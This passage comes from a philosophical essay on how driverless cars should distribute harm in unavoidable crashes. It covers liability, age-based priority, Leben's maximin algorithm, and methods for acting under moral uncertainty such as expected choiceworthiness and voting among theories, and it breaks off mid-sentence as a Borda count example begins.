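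Parfit's reply to Taurek also applies here. Many people would think that a passenger who could steer is permitted to refuse to die for strangers. She has that permission because her own life is at stake, and the designer's is not. Kauppinen accordingly treats the programmer as a third party who should not favour the user. The firm could answer that parents may put their own children first even when the parents are in no danger, so special ties don't require a personal risk. It is doubtful whether a sale creates such a tie, though a taxi company carrying a passenger seems to have a better case than a manufacturer that sold the car years ago.

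### Who created the danger

Now suppose the three pedestrians jumped a barrier and ran into the road against the lights. In a similar case from Kauppinen, three students racing each other home from a party leap over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks steering towards Sven would be wrong, even though more people would probably survive.

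Kauppinen says that the students are liable to bear the risk, meaning that they have lost their right not to be harmed in this way, even if they don't deserve harm and aren't blameworthy. On his account, a person becomes liable by voluntarily doing something that she could have known might endanger someone, when she had a reasonable alternative. He contrasts the students with three marathon runners who follow misleading signs off a closed route and into traffic. The runners also cause the emergency, but they could not have known that they would, so he would have the driver steer towards the one person.

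Kauppinen argues that it would be unfair for Sven to bear the harm when the students lose a gamble they took. He also draws on Scanlon's idea that people have a weaker complaint about a harm if they had a real opportunity to avoid it. Someone who stays out of the road has used that opportunity, so she has a strong objection to a rule that makes her bear the harm from someone else's choice.

The principle looks harsh when the fault is small. A woman who crosses an apparently empty street against a red light may meet all of Kauppinen's conditions, and so may thirty wedding guests who step into the road for a photograph. The principle could then imply that the car should hit all thirty to spare one careful pedestrian. Kauppinen says that liability comes in degrees and that other considerations, such as preventing a catastrophe, can override it. But a designer would need to know how many careless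 people outweigh a careful one, and he does not say.

The same account also applies to the passengers. They chose to travel in a heavy, fast machine that could endanger others, and they could often have travelled another way. Kauppinen imagines a well-maintained driverless car that careers towards a woman sunbathing in a park and can avoid her only by going into a ravine. He concludes that the car should by default direct more of the risk to its user. In the original brake-failure case, this would favour hitting the barrier, unless killing two people instead of one outweighs such slight liability. His example has only one person on each side, so it doesn't settle whether the numbers outweigh liability.

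Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that a user whose car crashes has done nothing different from other users and is simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck can excuse someone from blame without making it fair for a stranger to bear the harm. Since a careful user is only slightly liable, the user and the stranger should ideally share the harm. They cannot share a death, so he suggests that the car might choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering the user. Putting most of the risk on the car's occupants is harder to defend when they include a child who did not choose the trip, or a passenger on the way to hospital who may have had no reasonable alternative. Neither is liable by Kauppinen's own conditions, but the car would still endanger them.

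A car also has trouble telling reckless students from lost runners. Kauppinen thought this would be impossible for cars of the near future, though he was writing when they still sometimes misread traffic lights. Their perception has improved since then, but their cameras still can't see a misleading sign around the corner. He suggests that people might have to drive in places where such judgments matter, and accepts that this would probably cause more accidents. On Waymo's own figures, human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars, so having people drive to avoid hitting the wrong person would lead to many more injuries.

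### Age and years of life left

The car in the original case knows nobody's age. Suppose instead that it knows the bystander is 8, the passengers are 40 and the pedestrians are all 75. If they could expect another 74, 42 and 12 years of life respectively, the losses look like this:

| Action | Deaths | Years of life lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 3 | 36 |
| Hit the barrier | 2 | 84 |
| Swerve | 1 | 74 |

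Someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible will choose the option with more deaths if the people it saves have more years left in total. The argument is that death is bad because a person loses the rest of their life, and a child loses more than an older person does.

The fair-innings argument, better known from debates about rationing health care, supports the same conclusion for a different reason. It holds that everyone has a claim to a reasonable span of life, say 70 years, and that people who have not yet had it should take priority over those who have. Parfit, writing about pain rather than age, argues that to find out who would be worst off, we must compare whole lives, including what people have already suffered. If past benefits count in the same way, a child who dies at 8 is much worse off than someone who dies at 75, which supports the fair-innings argument.

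Both arguments support the common preference for saving a child over a very old person, but they can favour different people when one is ill. If two people are both 30 and one has a disease that will kill her within five years, counting years favours the healthy person, which seems to punish the other for being ill. The fair-innings argument gives no reason to prefer the healthy person, and it may even favour the patient, since she will never reach 70. But its cut-off at that age gives a person of 69 a strong claim and a person of 71 a weak one, though they may have lived almost identical lives. Making the claim shrink gradually with age removes the jump but gives a 30-year-old priority over a 31-year-old. Critics of both arguments add that an old woman who wants to go on living stands to lose everything she has left, just as a young one does.

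### Leben's algorithm

Derek Leben tries to avoid adding up lives or years with an algorithm that gives the person least likely to survive the best possible chance. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) derives it from John Rawls's original position, an imagined negotiation in which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. Leben assumes they would use maximin, the rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible.

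The blog post *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a car with one passenger that can either slow down and hit four pedestrians or swerve and hit a wall. The expected deaths in the last column follow from the survival chances given in the post.

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Worst chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
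| Slow down | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

The car slows down because 0.05 is better than 0.01, even though slowing down kills nearly four people on average and swerving would kill about one. If the two values were swapped, the car would swerve. Its choice depends on a small difference that a real car could hardly measure.

Keeling objects that the people in Leben's original position are choosing between gambles on survival, and maximin is a poor way to choose between gambles. A sensible person will accept a slightly higher chance of the worst outcome if that chance is small enough and the gamble is otherwise much better, but maximin does not allow this. In the table, a chooser who is equally likely to be any of the five people has a 79 percent chance of surviving if the car swerves and a 24 percent chance if it slows down. It's hard to see why self-interest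 would lead her to follow maximin and have the car slow down.

Rawls himself may have agreed with Keeling. According to *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, he rejected the view that maximin is rational when people know the probabilities, as Leben's algorithm assumes the car does. Parfit adds that Rawls would not apply the principle to individuals. Leben's proposal therefore needs a defense that doesn't depend on Rawls. One merit is that many people's smaller complaints cannot add up to outweigh the complaint of the worst-off person. Leben also defends the odd result in the table by pointing out that every moral rule has some counterintuitive results if followed consistently.

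Leben's procedure also has a problem with ties. In the brake-failure case, someone has no chance of survival whatever the car does, so the worst chance is 0 for every action. The procedure then removes the tied values and compares what remains. If the car removes one 0 per action at a time, swerving wins because it runs out of zeros first. If the car removes all the zeros at once, only survivors remain on each list, so the actions tie again and the car chooses at random. The blog post's wording suggests the second method, which would make three deaths as acceptable as one.

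According to the post, Leben would allow designers to add health-adjusted years of life to the calculation. The car would need everyone's score before the crash, and people might have to carry devices that transmitted it. A cruder system could estimate age from height, but it would give short adults the priority meant for children.

### Why argument has not ended the dispute

Perhaps philosophers start from conflicting intuitions and have no agreed way to rank them. The debate over numbers fits this explanation well. Parfit repeatedly shows that three plausible claims cannot all be true, then asks which one the reader finds least plausible. Taurek gives up a different claim than most people would, and logic alone can't show that he chose wrongly. Doggett's exchange with Kamm and Scanlon reaches a similar impasse over how much difference Christine should make. Tenenbaum was still discussing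 the duty to save the larger group in *Can’t Kant Count?* (2023), 46 years after Taurek's paper.

Still, argument has had some effect. *Don’t Count on Taurek* (2014) notes that even many non-consequentialists think scepticism about numbers goes too far. If conflicting intuitions are the main problem, a designer should test her principle on many cases and notice which of her intuitions it overrides, though she should not expect this to make her certain. She might find that her dislike of swerving disappears when the road bends, which would be a reason to trust that dislike less.

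A different explanation is that the values at stake have no common scale. A designer may be unable to say whether it is worse to steer into one bystander who would otherwise be safe or to let the car hit three pedestrians. If she thought the two were equally bad, adding a fourth pedestrian would settle the matter, so if she is still torn with four, and with five, she doesn't regard them as equal. There may be no exact number of pedestrians whose lives balance the bystander's claim, or there may be one that she doesn't know, and she can't easily tell which by introspection.

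The lack of a common scale cannot be complete, because almost everyone would swerve to save a million people. Parfit similarly says that we can compare one person's pains only roughly, but still meaningfully. So there may be a range of cases in which no answer is better than the others, with clear answers outside it. A designer who believes this shouldn't spend years looking for the correct weight. But a planner that adds up risks needs a number, so the designer can choose one from the range of acceptable weights, admit that others would have been just as good, and apply it consistently.

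Rawls thought that in a free society, reasonable people who think carefully will reach different moral and religious views, because the evidence is complicated, people weigh the same considerations differently, and their experiences shape how they do it. He called the result reasonable pluralism. One of the views may be true, but the people who reject it need not be stupid or selfish. The disagreement between Taurek and Parfit looks like an example, since they knew the same facts and neither had anything to gain from the answer.

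Reasonable pluralism matters most to a designer who is sure she is right. If Rawls is correct, her certainty doesn't entitle her to impose her rule on people who reasonably reject it, and she needs a justification they could also accept. Rawls meant this mainly for a society's constitution and basic questions of justice, so a firm might say that crash software is too minor to qualify. That would be hard to justify to a bystander whose life is at stake in a decision made by a company he has never dealt with. Reasonable pluralism mostly changes the question from what the car should do to who may decide and on what grounds, so it doesn't settle which rule to choose.

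Finally, there may be no fact about who should die. Some philosophers think that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts, or that they try to describe facts that don't exist. Others believe in moral facts but think there are none in hard cases, much as there is no fact about how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Long disagreement is only weak evidence for any of these views. Geologists argued for decades about whether continents move, even though there was a fact about it. Agreement about easier cases also needs explaining, but shared attitudes could explain it as well as shared knowledge could.

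If there are no moral facts, a designer cannot be uncertain, in the ordinary sense, about which moral view is correct, and consulting experts on ethics won't bring her closer to the truth. She still has to write the software, and she and everyone else will still care what it does. She would have to find an arrangement that people with different attitudes can accept. If moral facts are missing only in hard cases, she is much like someone whose values have no common scale. She can choose freely within some range of options but can still make a mistake by choosing outside it.

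These explanations are compatible, and different ones may be right about different parts of the dispute. Conflicting intuitions seem to explain the argument about numbers of lives, while the conflict between numbers and the bystander's rights looks more like the result of having no common scale for comparing them. The disagreement itself gives the least support to the claim that there is no fact about whose life to protect.

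### Where the views agree

People who disagree about whose life to protect still agree about some cases. Hardly anyone thinks that a car should kill a person when it could stop without hurting anybody, or that it should run over a child to save its paintwork. Taurek and Parfit both think that people should save a stranger's umbrella only when they would give up little to do so. In Kauppinen's example, a cyclist should keep the use of her arm even if a thousand car owners lose their cars.

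Most views also put people before animals, and the Moral Machine found the same preference among the public. Consequentialists usually think a person has more to lose than a deer, and many deontologists think people have rights that animals lack. Some defenders of animals reject this reasoning, but few of them would have a car kill a pedestrian to spare a dog. This agreement is useful because American drivers hit wildlife far more often than they face the brake-failure case.

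Ranking humans above animals doesn't settle how much risk to a person is acceptable to save an animal. Suppose a car is certain to avoid killing a dog if it brakes hard, but braking that hard gives a passenger a one-in-a-million chance of a broken wrist. Many people who put humans first would still want the car to brake. If the chance were one in ten, most would probably want it to hit the dog, so the designer has to choose a threshold between those two figures.

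## Averaging across moral theories

If a designer finds no decisive argument about whose life to protect, she may divide her belief among several views. Suppose again that she has a credence of 0.6 in minimising deaths (Theory A) and 0.4 in a ban on redirecting harm onto a safe bystander (Theory B). In the brake-failure case, Theory A favours swerving and Theory B forbids it. She could treat this like any other gamble and consider both how likely each theory is to be right and how much is at stake if it is. But first she needs a reason to think her doubts should affect the car's behaviour at all.

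### Whether to hedge at all

Ted Lockhart defended moral hedging in a 2000 book. The main argument for hedging compares moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts, and MacAskill and colleagues develop this comparison using an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor cannot tell which of two diseases her patient has, and thinks each equally likely. One drug completely cures the first disease but kills anyone who has the second, and another drug does the reverse. A third drug almost completely cures both. She should give the third drug, although she knows that one of the others would be better.

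In a moral version of the example, the doctor knows all the facts. She can give a drug to a woman, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She thinks the chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count as much as a human's or not at all. Splitting the drug produces 49 units of welfare instead of 50 if only humans count, and 98 instead of 100 if both count. Splitting is slightly wrong on either view, but giving all of it to one patient risks a serious wrong. Splitting therefore seems sensible, just as the third drug did.

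Hedging between moral theories is easiest to defend when the chosen action is no worse than the alternatives under any of them. Suppose the car can only stay on course or hit the barrier. Hitting the barrier is better under Theory A, while the two actions are equally good under Theory B because neither redirects harm onto a bystander. A designer who is sure that one of these two theories is right has a reason to choose the barrier and no reason against it, even if she thinks Theory B is much more likely to be right.

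We can assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike diseases, are not a matter of chance. The thousandth digit of pi isn't a matter of chance either, but MacAskill and colleagues point out that a person who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7. People also can't always tell whether their uncertainty is factual or moral. Someone may avoid eating chicken because she is unsure whether chickens are persons, without knowing whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

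Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden think people should ignore moral uncertainty. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, quotes Hedden's reason for treating it differently from factual uncertainty. Ignorance of facts about the world can excuse someone because those facts may be impossible to discover, but moral facts are accessible in principle, so ignorance of them arguably excuses nobody. Harman adds that a person who wrongly believes her action is required doesn't care enough about whatever makes it wrong. Van de Poel replies that moral facts may be inaccessible in practice even to a serious person, and that it is unclear what else someone who has tried hard to find them should do. This reply seems right, since a designer with a deadline is unlikely to settle whether the number of lives saved matters. Hedden and Harman are also talking mainly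 about blame, which is a different question from what the designer should install.

Weatherson raises a different objection, that hedging shows a fetish for morality. Someone who spares the bystander because hitting him "might be wrong" seems to care more about her own record than about him. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person can care about both. The objection is also weaker against a designer than against a friend or a parent, because the bystander has good reason to care what the car does but little reason to care about its designer's motives.

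Weatherson also points to a regress. A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right may be unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, then unsure how to deal with the new uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that any person is uncertain at infinitely many levels, so at some level she will have an answer. But a designer who takes her moral doubts seriously still has to choose a rule for handling them, and that choice can change the decision. Van de Poel applied six such rules to an invented choice about a pandemic lockdown, using the same three moral theories and the same credences each time. No lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full lockdown each came out best, or tied for best, under at least one rule.

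### Following the favourite theory

Under My Favourite Theory, one acts on the single moral theory in which one has most credence. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend a version of this rule. With a credence of 0.6 in Theory A, the designer makes the car swerve, no matter how wrong that would be if Theory B were correct. She never has to compare the stakes across theories, and she can justify her choice simply by saying that three deaths are worse than one. When the favourite theory is indifferent between options, Gustafsson and Torpman use another theory to break the tie. If Theory B were her favourite and the car could only stay on course or hit the barrier, she would follow Theory A and choose the barrier.

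The rule's most obvious problem is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.51 in a theory on which an action is slightly better than the alternative, and 0.49 in a theory on which the same action is a grave wrong. Most people would avoid the action. Gustafsson and Torpman reply that this intuition requires comparing stakes across the two theories, which they think is impossible. Van de Poel is also sceptical of such comparisons, but notes that this example needs only a modest one. Someone can judge that "grave" on one theory outweighs "slight" on another without assigning numbers to either.

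The result also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she realises that what she called Theory A is really two theories, one that counts every death equally and one that gives extra weight to the deaths of children. If she has a credence of 0.3 in each, her favourite is now Theory B, and the car stays on course. Yet the car has no information about anyone's age, so both new theories favour swerving, and she is as confident as before that swerving is right.

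Gustafsson and Torpman propose treating two theories as versions of one only if the decision-maker is certain she will never face a situation in which they disagree. That does not help here, because a fleet of cars will probably meet some children. Their proposal can also leave the favourite theory with very little support. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 2 percent credence in utilitarianism, which favours the largest total benefit, and 1 percent in each of 98 versions of a view that prioritises the worse off. If the 98 versions agree about the present choice but would disagree about another, My Favourite Theory requires her to follow utilitarianism, although she is 98 percent sure it is wrong. Van de Poel writes that Gustafsson and Torpman seem willing to accept such results until someone finds a better way to count theories.

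A natural fix is to choose the action most likely to be right, whichever theories support it. MacAskill and colleagues call this My Favourite Option. Under this rule, the car swerves no matter how finely the designer divides Theory A. But the rule also ignores the stakes, and it rules out splitting the drug between the woman and the chimpanzee, because the doctor is certain that splitting it is slightly wrong.

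### Expected choiceworthiness

Averaging takes the stakes into account. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory supports an option. The expected choiceworthiness of an action $a$ is

$$EC(a) = \sum_{T} p(T)\,CW(a,T)$$

where $p(T)$ is the decision-maker's credence in theory $T$, and $CW(a,T)$ is the choiceworthiness of the action on that theory. MacAskill and colleagues think that a decision-maker should choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness whenever she can work it out.

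Suppose the car cannot reach the barrier, so it can only stay on course or swerve. On Theory A, each death scores −1. Theory B contains only the prohibition, so staying on course scores 0 and swerving scores −$k$.

| Action | Theory A (credence 0.6) | Theory B (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | −3 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Swerve | −1 | −$k$ | −0.6 − 0.4$k$ |

Swerving is better when −0.6 − 0.4$k$ is greater than −1.8, that is, when $k$ is below 3. With the designer's credences unchanged, the car swerves if $k$ is 2, because swerving scores −1.4, and stays on course if $k$ is 5, because swerving scores −2.6.

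Here $k$ is the exchange rate between the theories: the number of deaths that would be as bad, if Theory A is right, as redirecting harm onto the bystander would be if Theory B is right. Neither theory determines $k$, because Theory A contains no prohibition on redirecting harm and Theory B does not measure anything in deaths. Multiplying all of Theory B's scores by ten would not change how it ranks the options, but it could change which option has the better average.

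The designer may not need an exact value. If her credence in Theory A is $p$, the car should swerve whenever

$$k < \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

The limit is 2 at a credence of 0.5, 3 at 0.6 and 18 at 0.9. A designer who thinks her credence lies between 0.5 and 0.7 gets a limit between 2 and about 4.7. If she is confident that $k$ is around 1, or around 20, the answer is the same for any credence in that range. The calculation is least helpful when she thinks the theories are about equally plausible and has no idea how their stakes compare.

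### Comparing the stakes

MacAskill and colleagues argue that people often compare stakes across moral views. Someone may say that she used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong but now finds it outrageous, and others will understand her. Comparison is easiest when two theories differ in only one respect. A designer who is unsure whether a dog's death matters can assume that a human death is equally bad on both views, and then ask how bad the dog's death would be in comparison if it did matter.

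She could try something similar with a more moderate version of Theory B, on which deaths count as they do on Theory A but redirecting harm onto a bystander is an additional wrong, as bad as $j$ extra deaths. Staying on course then scores −3 on both theories. Swerving scores −1 on Theory A and −1 − $j$ on the moderate theory. The average for swerving is therefore −1 − 0.4$j$, and the car should swerve if $j$ is below 5.

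To find $j$, she can ask how many pedestrians would have to be in danger before someone with the moderate theory would be torn about swerving. If the answer is five, the four extra deaths balance the wrong of redirecting harm, so $j$ is 4 and the car swerves to save three. If the answer is eleven, $j$ is 10 and the car stays on course. The moderate theory supplies an exchange rate because it has a limit and measures deaths in the same unit as Theory A. Someone who thinks the car must never be steered into a safe person, whatever the numbers, cannot answer the question.

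Two theories can also appear to share a unit when they don't. Suppose one theory counts all years of life equally, while another gives priority to people who have had fewer years, by valuing a life at the square root of its length. Both theories hold that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one, but MacAskill and colleagues show that saving one person still can't serve as a common unit. Giving nine more years to a person of 16 is worth 9 on the first theory and $\sqrt{25}-\sqrt{16}=1$ on the second. For a person of 64, it is still worth 9 on the first but only $\sqrt{73}-\sqrt{64}$, or about 0.54, on the second. One square-root unit is therefore worth 9 years if the designer uses the 16-year-old to set the exchange rate, and about 17 if she uses the 64-year-old.

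In an example from Hedden, one theory's stakes swamp another's. Someone can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If everyone starts with a happiness of 1, the total rises from 6 billion to 12 billion, while the average falls by 0.5. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, the theory that favours the larger total has 12 billion times as much at stake. The decision-maker should then raise the population unless she is more than 99.9999999916 percent confident that the average is what matters. Hedden thinks this seems crazy, and that changing the unit would not help, because one theory would still swamp the other for small population increases and be swamped by it for large ones.

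MacAskill and colleagues reply that such examples show at most that some theories cannot be compared. That is fair, but it is of limited help to the designer, because their own illustration of the problem is very close to her choice between Theory B and Theory A. They use a theory of rights that forbids killing one person to save fifty and a utilitarian theory that requires it. They also suggest that there may be a universal scale of choiceworthiness, grounded in moral reality. Van de Poel objects that even if such a scale exists, nobody can tell from its existence alone which numbers to write in the table.

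### Giving theories an equal say

When theories have no common scale, a designer can give them an artificial one, which is called normalisation. Lockhart's version treats every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that rate almost every action as either best or worst. Applied across all possible situations, Lockhart's rule could forbid someone from lying to a murderer at the door to protect her family, even if she had only 1 percent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent in utilitarianism.

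They prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores are spread. For each theory, the designer subtracts the average score from each option's score and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. They argue that a theory on which all options are equally good never affects a decision, so a theory has more influence the further its scores are from uniform. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so setting every standard deviation to 1 gives theories with the same credence an "equal say".

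With only two options, this normalization removes any difference in how strongly theories prefer one option to the other. If a theory prefers one option by any amount, each score lies half the gap from their average, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the better option always gets +1 and the worse one −1. In the table above, swerving becomes +1 on Theory A and −1 on Theory B, whatever the value of $k$. Swerving then has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while staying on course has −0.2, so the car swerves.

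The same holds for any number of theories. A theory that ranks the options equally has no effect, every other theory counts in proportion to its credence, and the option with more total credence behind it wins. So normalisation gives the same result here as My Favourite Option, which MacAskill and colleagues reject for ignoring the stakes. They could answer that if two theories really cannot be compared, there is no fact about their relative stakes to ignore. But the method gives little help to a designer who believes that redirecting harm would be far worse than letting two more people die, because it discards that belief.

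If the barrier is within reach again, hitting it scores −2 on Theory A and 0 on Theory B. The normalised scores are as follows.

| Action | Theory A, normalised | Theory B, normalised | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | −1.22 | 0.71 | −0.45 |
| Hit the barrier | 0 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Swerve | 1.22 | −1.41 | 0.17 |

The car hits the barrier, which looks like a reasonable compromise because the barrier is second best on Theory A and perfectly acceptable on Theory B. Now suppose the car can no longer stay on course. It had already rejected that option, so losing it should not matter. But with only two options left, the side with more credence wins again, and the car swerves into the bystander instead. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their method can behave like this and do not think it a decisive objection. This behavior is harder to accept in a planner, which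 may gain or lose options many times a second.

The number of similar options can matter too. A planner might list ten slightly different ways of hitting the barrier. If each one counts as a separate option, the spreads change by different amounts under the two theories, and swerving comes out just ahead. The remedy is to weight each option by its share of the space of possibilities, so that ten near-copies together count as much as the one option they replaced. The designer then has to choose the weights.

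The designer could instead normalise over every conceivable choice, not just the options in front of the car. One emergency could then matter more than another under the same theory. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reject this approach, partly because nobody can survey every conceivable option. A designer could perhaps use a large set of simulated crashes and near misses, but her results would then depend on which ones she included. Someone who wanted the bystander to count for less could add scenarios in which even more was at stake under Theory B.

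### Fanaticism and absolute prohibitions

Without normalisation, a theory can dominate the average even if the designer thinks it is almost certainly false. If $k$ were a million, a credence of about one in 500,000 in Theory B would be enough to keep the car on course. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. If Theory B prohibits swerving absolutely and counts it as infinitely bad, any credence above zero is enough. It would be overconfident to avoid this by giving absolute prohibitions no credence at all, since Kant seems to have believed in some.

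The problem gets worse when she considers more than one such theory, because the formula then gives no advice instead of fanatical advice. She should presumably have some tiny credence in an absolute ban on letting the car hit the pedestrians in its path, and some in an absolute ban on killing the car's passengers. Every option then has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so the formula cannot rank them.

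MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that infinite stakes cause the same trouble when the uncertainty is about facts. A person who gives any credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers faces a similar calculation, and MacAskill and colleagues know of no wholly satisfactory solution to that either. They are right that moral uncertainty isn't special in this respect, but their reply doesn't help a designer who hoped to use the formula.

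MacAskill and colleagues also offer two ways to limit the influence of an absolute prohibition. One is to treat the prohibition as a theory that ranks actions without saying how much worse one is than another, and to combine it with other theories by a voting rule such as the Borda count. The other is to change how the theories are compared. If a death is equally bad on both theories, breaking the prohibition is infinitely worse than a death. But the designer could suppose that breaking the prohibition on Theory B is as bad as a death on Theory A, and that deaths on Theory B only break ties, which would make the stakes finite. They find the first comparison more intuitive but suggest dividing one's credence between the two. Even a fairly small credence in the second can then prevent the prohibition from always determining the choice. This seems too convenient, because the designer escapes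 an unwelcome result by giving some credence to a comparison that she has little independent reason to believe.

Absolute prohibitions are also hard to apply to risky actions. Van de Poel asks how a Kantian should judge an action with a 1 percent chance of using someone merely as a means. A similar problem arises whenever a car steers, because it might hit someone who would otherwise have been safe. If violating the prohibition counts as infinitely bad, even a minute chance of violating it is infinitely bad too, so the car could never steer. The prohibition might apply only above some level of risk, but someone has to set that level, and even a low limit per trip can allow many deaths across a large fleet. If the limit were one in a million per trip, a fleet making 10 million trips a day could kill about ten such people daily without exceeding it.

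### Proposals for machines

Designers can use averaging without waiting for philosophers to agree. They can build uncertainty about morality into the system and change the credence in each theory later. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, name Bhargava and Kim (2017), Bogosian (2017) and others among the researchers who have used moral uncertainty to combine the values of different groups in a society. The hard part is deciding which theories to include and how each one scores the actions, since a computer can do the averaging almost instantly.

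Szabo and Modgil argue that a machine's credences should also change with its situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can deal with only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains an unconscious patient, and the room on the left contains a stock of insulin that could save many diabetics if the country remains under military blockade. A simple rule to help anyone in immediate danger would send the robot to the right. Counting lives might send it to the left, but only if the blockade lasts, which the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to predict well. Szabo and Modgil would therefore reduce the robot's credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates the room on the left, but not when it evaluates the room on the right.

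If a robot's credences in moral theories vary with the action it is evaluating, a broad class of averaging methods can violate the weak Pareto principle, which says that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking should too. Suppose that utilitarianism gives the left room 10 and the right room 9, and that the simple rule, changed for this example, gives them 2 and 1. Suppose also that the robot's credences in utilitarianism and the simple rule are 0.5 and 0.5 when it evaluates the right room, but 0.1 and 0.9 when it evaluates the left. The right room then scores 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 and the left scores 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, so the robot goes right, although both theories rank the left room higher.

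Szabo and Modgil regard this as a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They think it reveals the limits of methods that ignore context, but it could equally be a reason not to adjust credences in this way. Whether the blockade will last is a factual question, and a utilitarian can already allow for it by counting the expected number of lives saved. A poor forecast should make the robot less confident in its prediction, not in utilitarianism. Goodall's formula makes the same separation between probability and severity. Szabo and Modgil do have a point about machines that cannot estimate the probabilities in time, but such machines may just need a rule that requires less prediction.

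Szabo and Modgil also discuss a driverless car in a tunnel. In a simulation, people judge that the car should swerve into the wall and kill its passenger rather than hit three pedestrians. In the real tunnel, the car could instead scrape along the wall, possibly injuring the passenger and seriously injuring one pedestrian. They think that sacrificing the passenger would then be more than morality requires, and that the utilitarian case for it should get less credence. They are right that people's judgment about two options may not hold when there is a third. The new option is a reason to reconsider which action is best, but it is less clear why it should make any moral theory less likely to be true.

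### Whose credences count

Everything so far has used the designer's own credences. That would be natural if she were the one at risk, but the bystander may die because the designer gives Theory A a 60 percent chance of being right.

Van de Poel rejects averaging for decisions that impose risks on others because he thinks the decision-maker must be able to state the moral reasons for believing that her choice is right on balance. In his lockdown example, a full lockdown has an expected choiceworthiness of 31, against 26 for each of the alternatives. If a government gave these scores as its justification, citizens could check the arithmetic but not the moral reasons for the decision. Likewise, if $k$ is 2, the bystander's family would be given only the scores for swerving (−1.4) and staying on course (−1.8).

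A firm could tell the family more than that. It could say that it thought three deaths were probably worse than one, that it took seriously the possibility that steering into a safe man would wrong him, and that it did not think this wrong grave enough to outweigh the difference. Those are moral reasons, even if the family rejects them. Van de Poel accepts that weighing reasons against each other can justify a decision, but thinks that multiplying them by credences makes it unclear how they were weighed. Publishing the credences and $k$ would make the weighing much clearer and show the family how much depended on a number the firm had chosen.

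Van de Poel would prefer decision-makers to consider moral uncertainty from the start of their deliberation, because it can itself give them reasons to act. For example, a designer who doubts that it is ever permissible to steer a car into a bystander has a reason to add a second, independent braking system. Averaging over the existing options would not suggest this. He also recommends imagining that each possible outcome has already happened, judging it by several moral theories, and avoiding any outcome that is unacceptable on a credible one. When the brakes have failed, however, every outcome may be unacceptable on some credible theory. Van de Poel concedes that the decision-maker might then have to look for the least unacceptable outcome, and that methods like averaging might help.

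His objection about legitimacy is harder to answer. Averaging assumes a single decision-maker, and nobody elected the designer. If two firms agree that $k$ is 2, but one has a credence of 0.6 in Theory A and the other 0.4, the limit for $k$ is 3 at the first firm and about 1.3 at the second. The first firm's cars therefore swerve and the second firm's stay on course, so whether the bystander lives depends on which firm made the car. A firm may also find it easy to believe moral theories that favour its paying passengers, and the formula doesn't correct for this. A regulator could make every firm use the same credences, but would still need a way to choose them.

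Credences could come from the public. Szabo and Modgil use the share of people who support a theory as its credence, so if 60 percent of people support Theory A, it gets 0.6. This addresses moral disagreement, but the credence is no longer an estimate of how likely the theory is to be correct. Suppose every resident of one town has a credence of 0.6 in Theory A and 0.4 in Theory B, while in another town 60 percent are certain of Theory A and the rest are certain of Theory B. The formula treats the towns alike. In the first, if everyone also agrees that $k$ is 2, each resident would choose swerving on reflection. In the second, 40 percent are certain that the car will do something forbidden, and they have no reason to accept a value of $k$ set by people who see nothing wrong with it.

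## Voting and bargaining among moral theories

A designer who averages across moral theories has to choose an exchange rate between them, such as $k$, and may have no good reason for any particular number. Voting avoids this problem because she needs to know only how each theory ranks the options. Some theories provide just a ranking. For example, someone can believe that swerving into a bystander is worse than hitting a barrier without having any view about how much worse. MacAskill and colleagues think that a decision-maker should make trade-offs even among such theories, rather than simply follow her favourite.

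### Three theories and a circle

Suppose the designer now takes three theories seriously. The first is that the car should cause the fewest deaths. The second is that it should cause as few deaths as it can without redirecting harm onto bystanders. The third is that it should protect its passengers first and otherwise interfere as little as possible. The theories rank the options in the brake-failure case as follows.

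| Theory | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | 0.40 | Swerve | Barrier | Stay |
| No redirecting | 0.35 | Barrier | Stay | Swerve |
| Passengers first | 0.25 | Stay | Swerve | Barrier |

Under My Favourite Theory, the designer follows the theory in which they have the most credence, so the car swerves. Yet the designer has a credence of 0.60 in theories on which staying on course is better.

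William MacAskill proposes using the Borda count, a voting rule that takes account of the whole ranking. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, he defines an option's Borda score on a theory as the number of options which that theory ranks below it. The designer multiplies each score by her credence in the theory and adds up the results:

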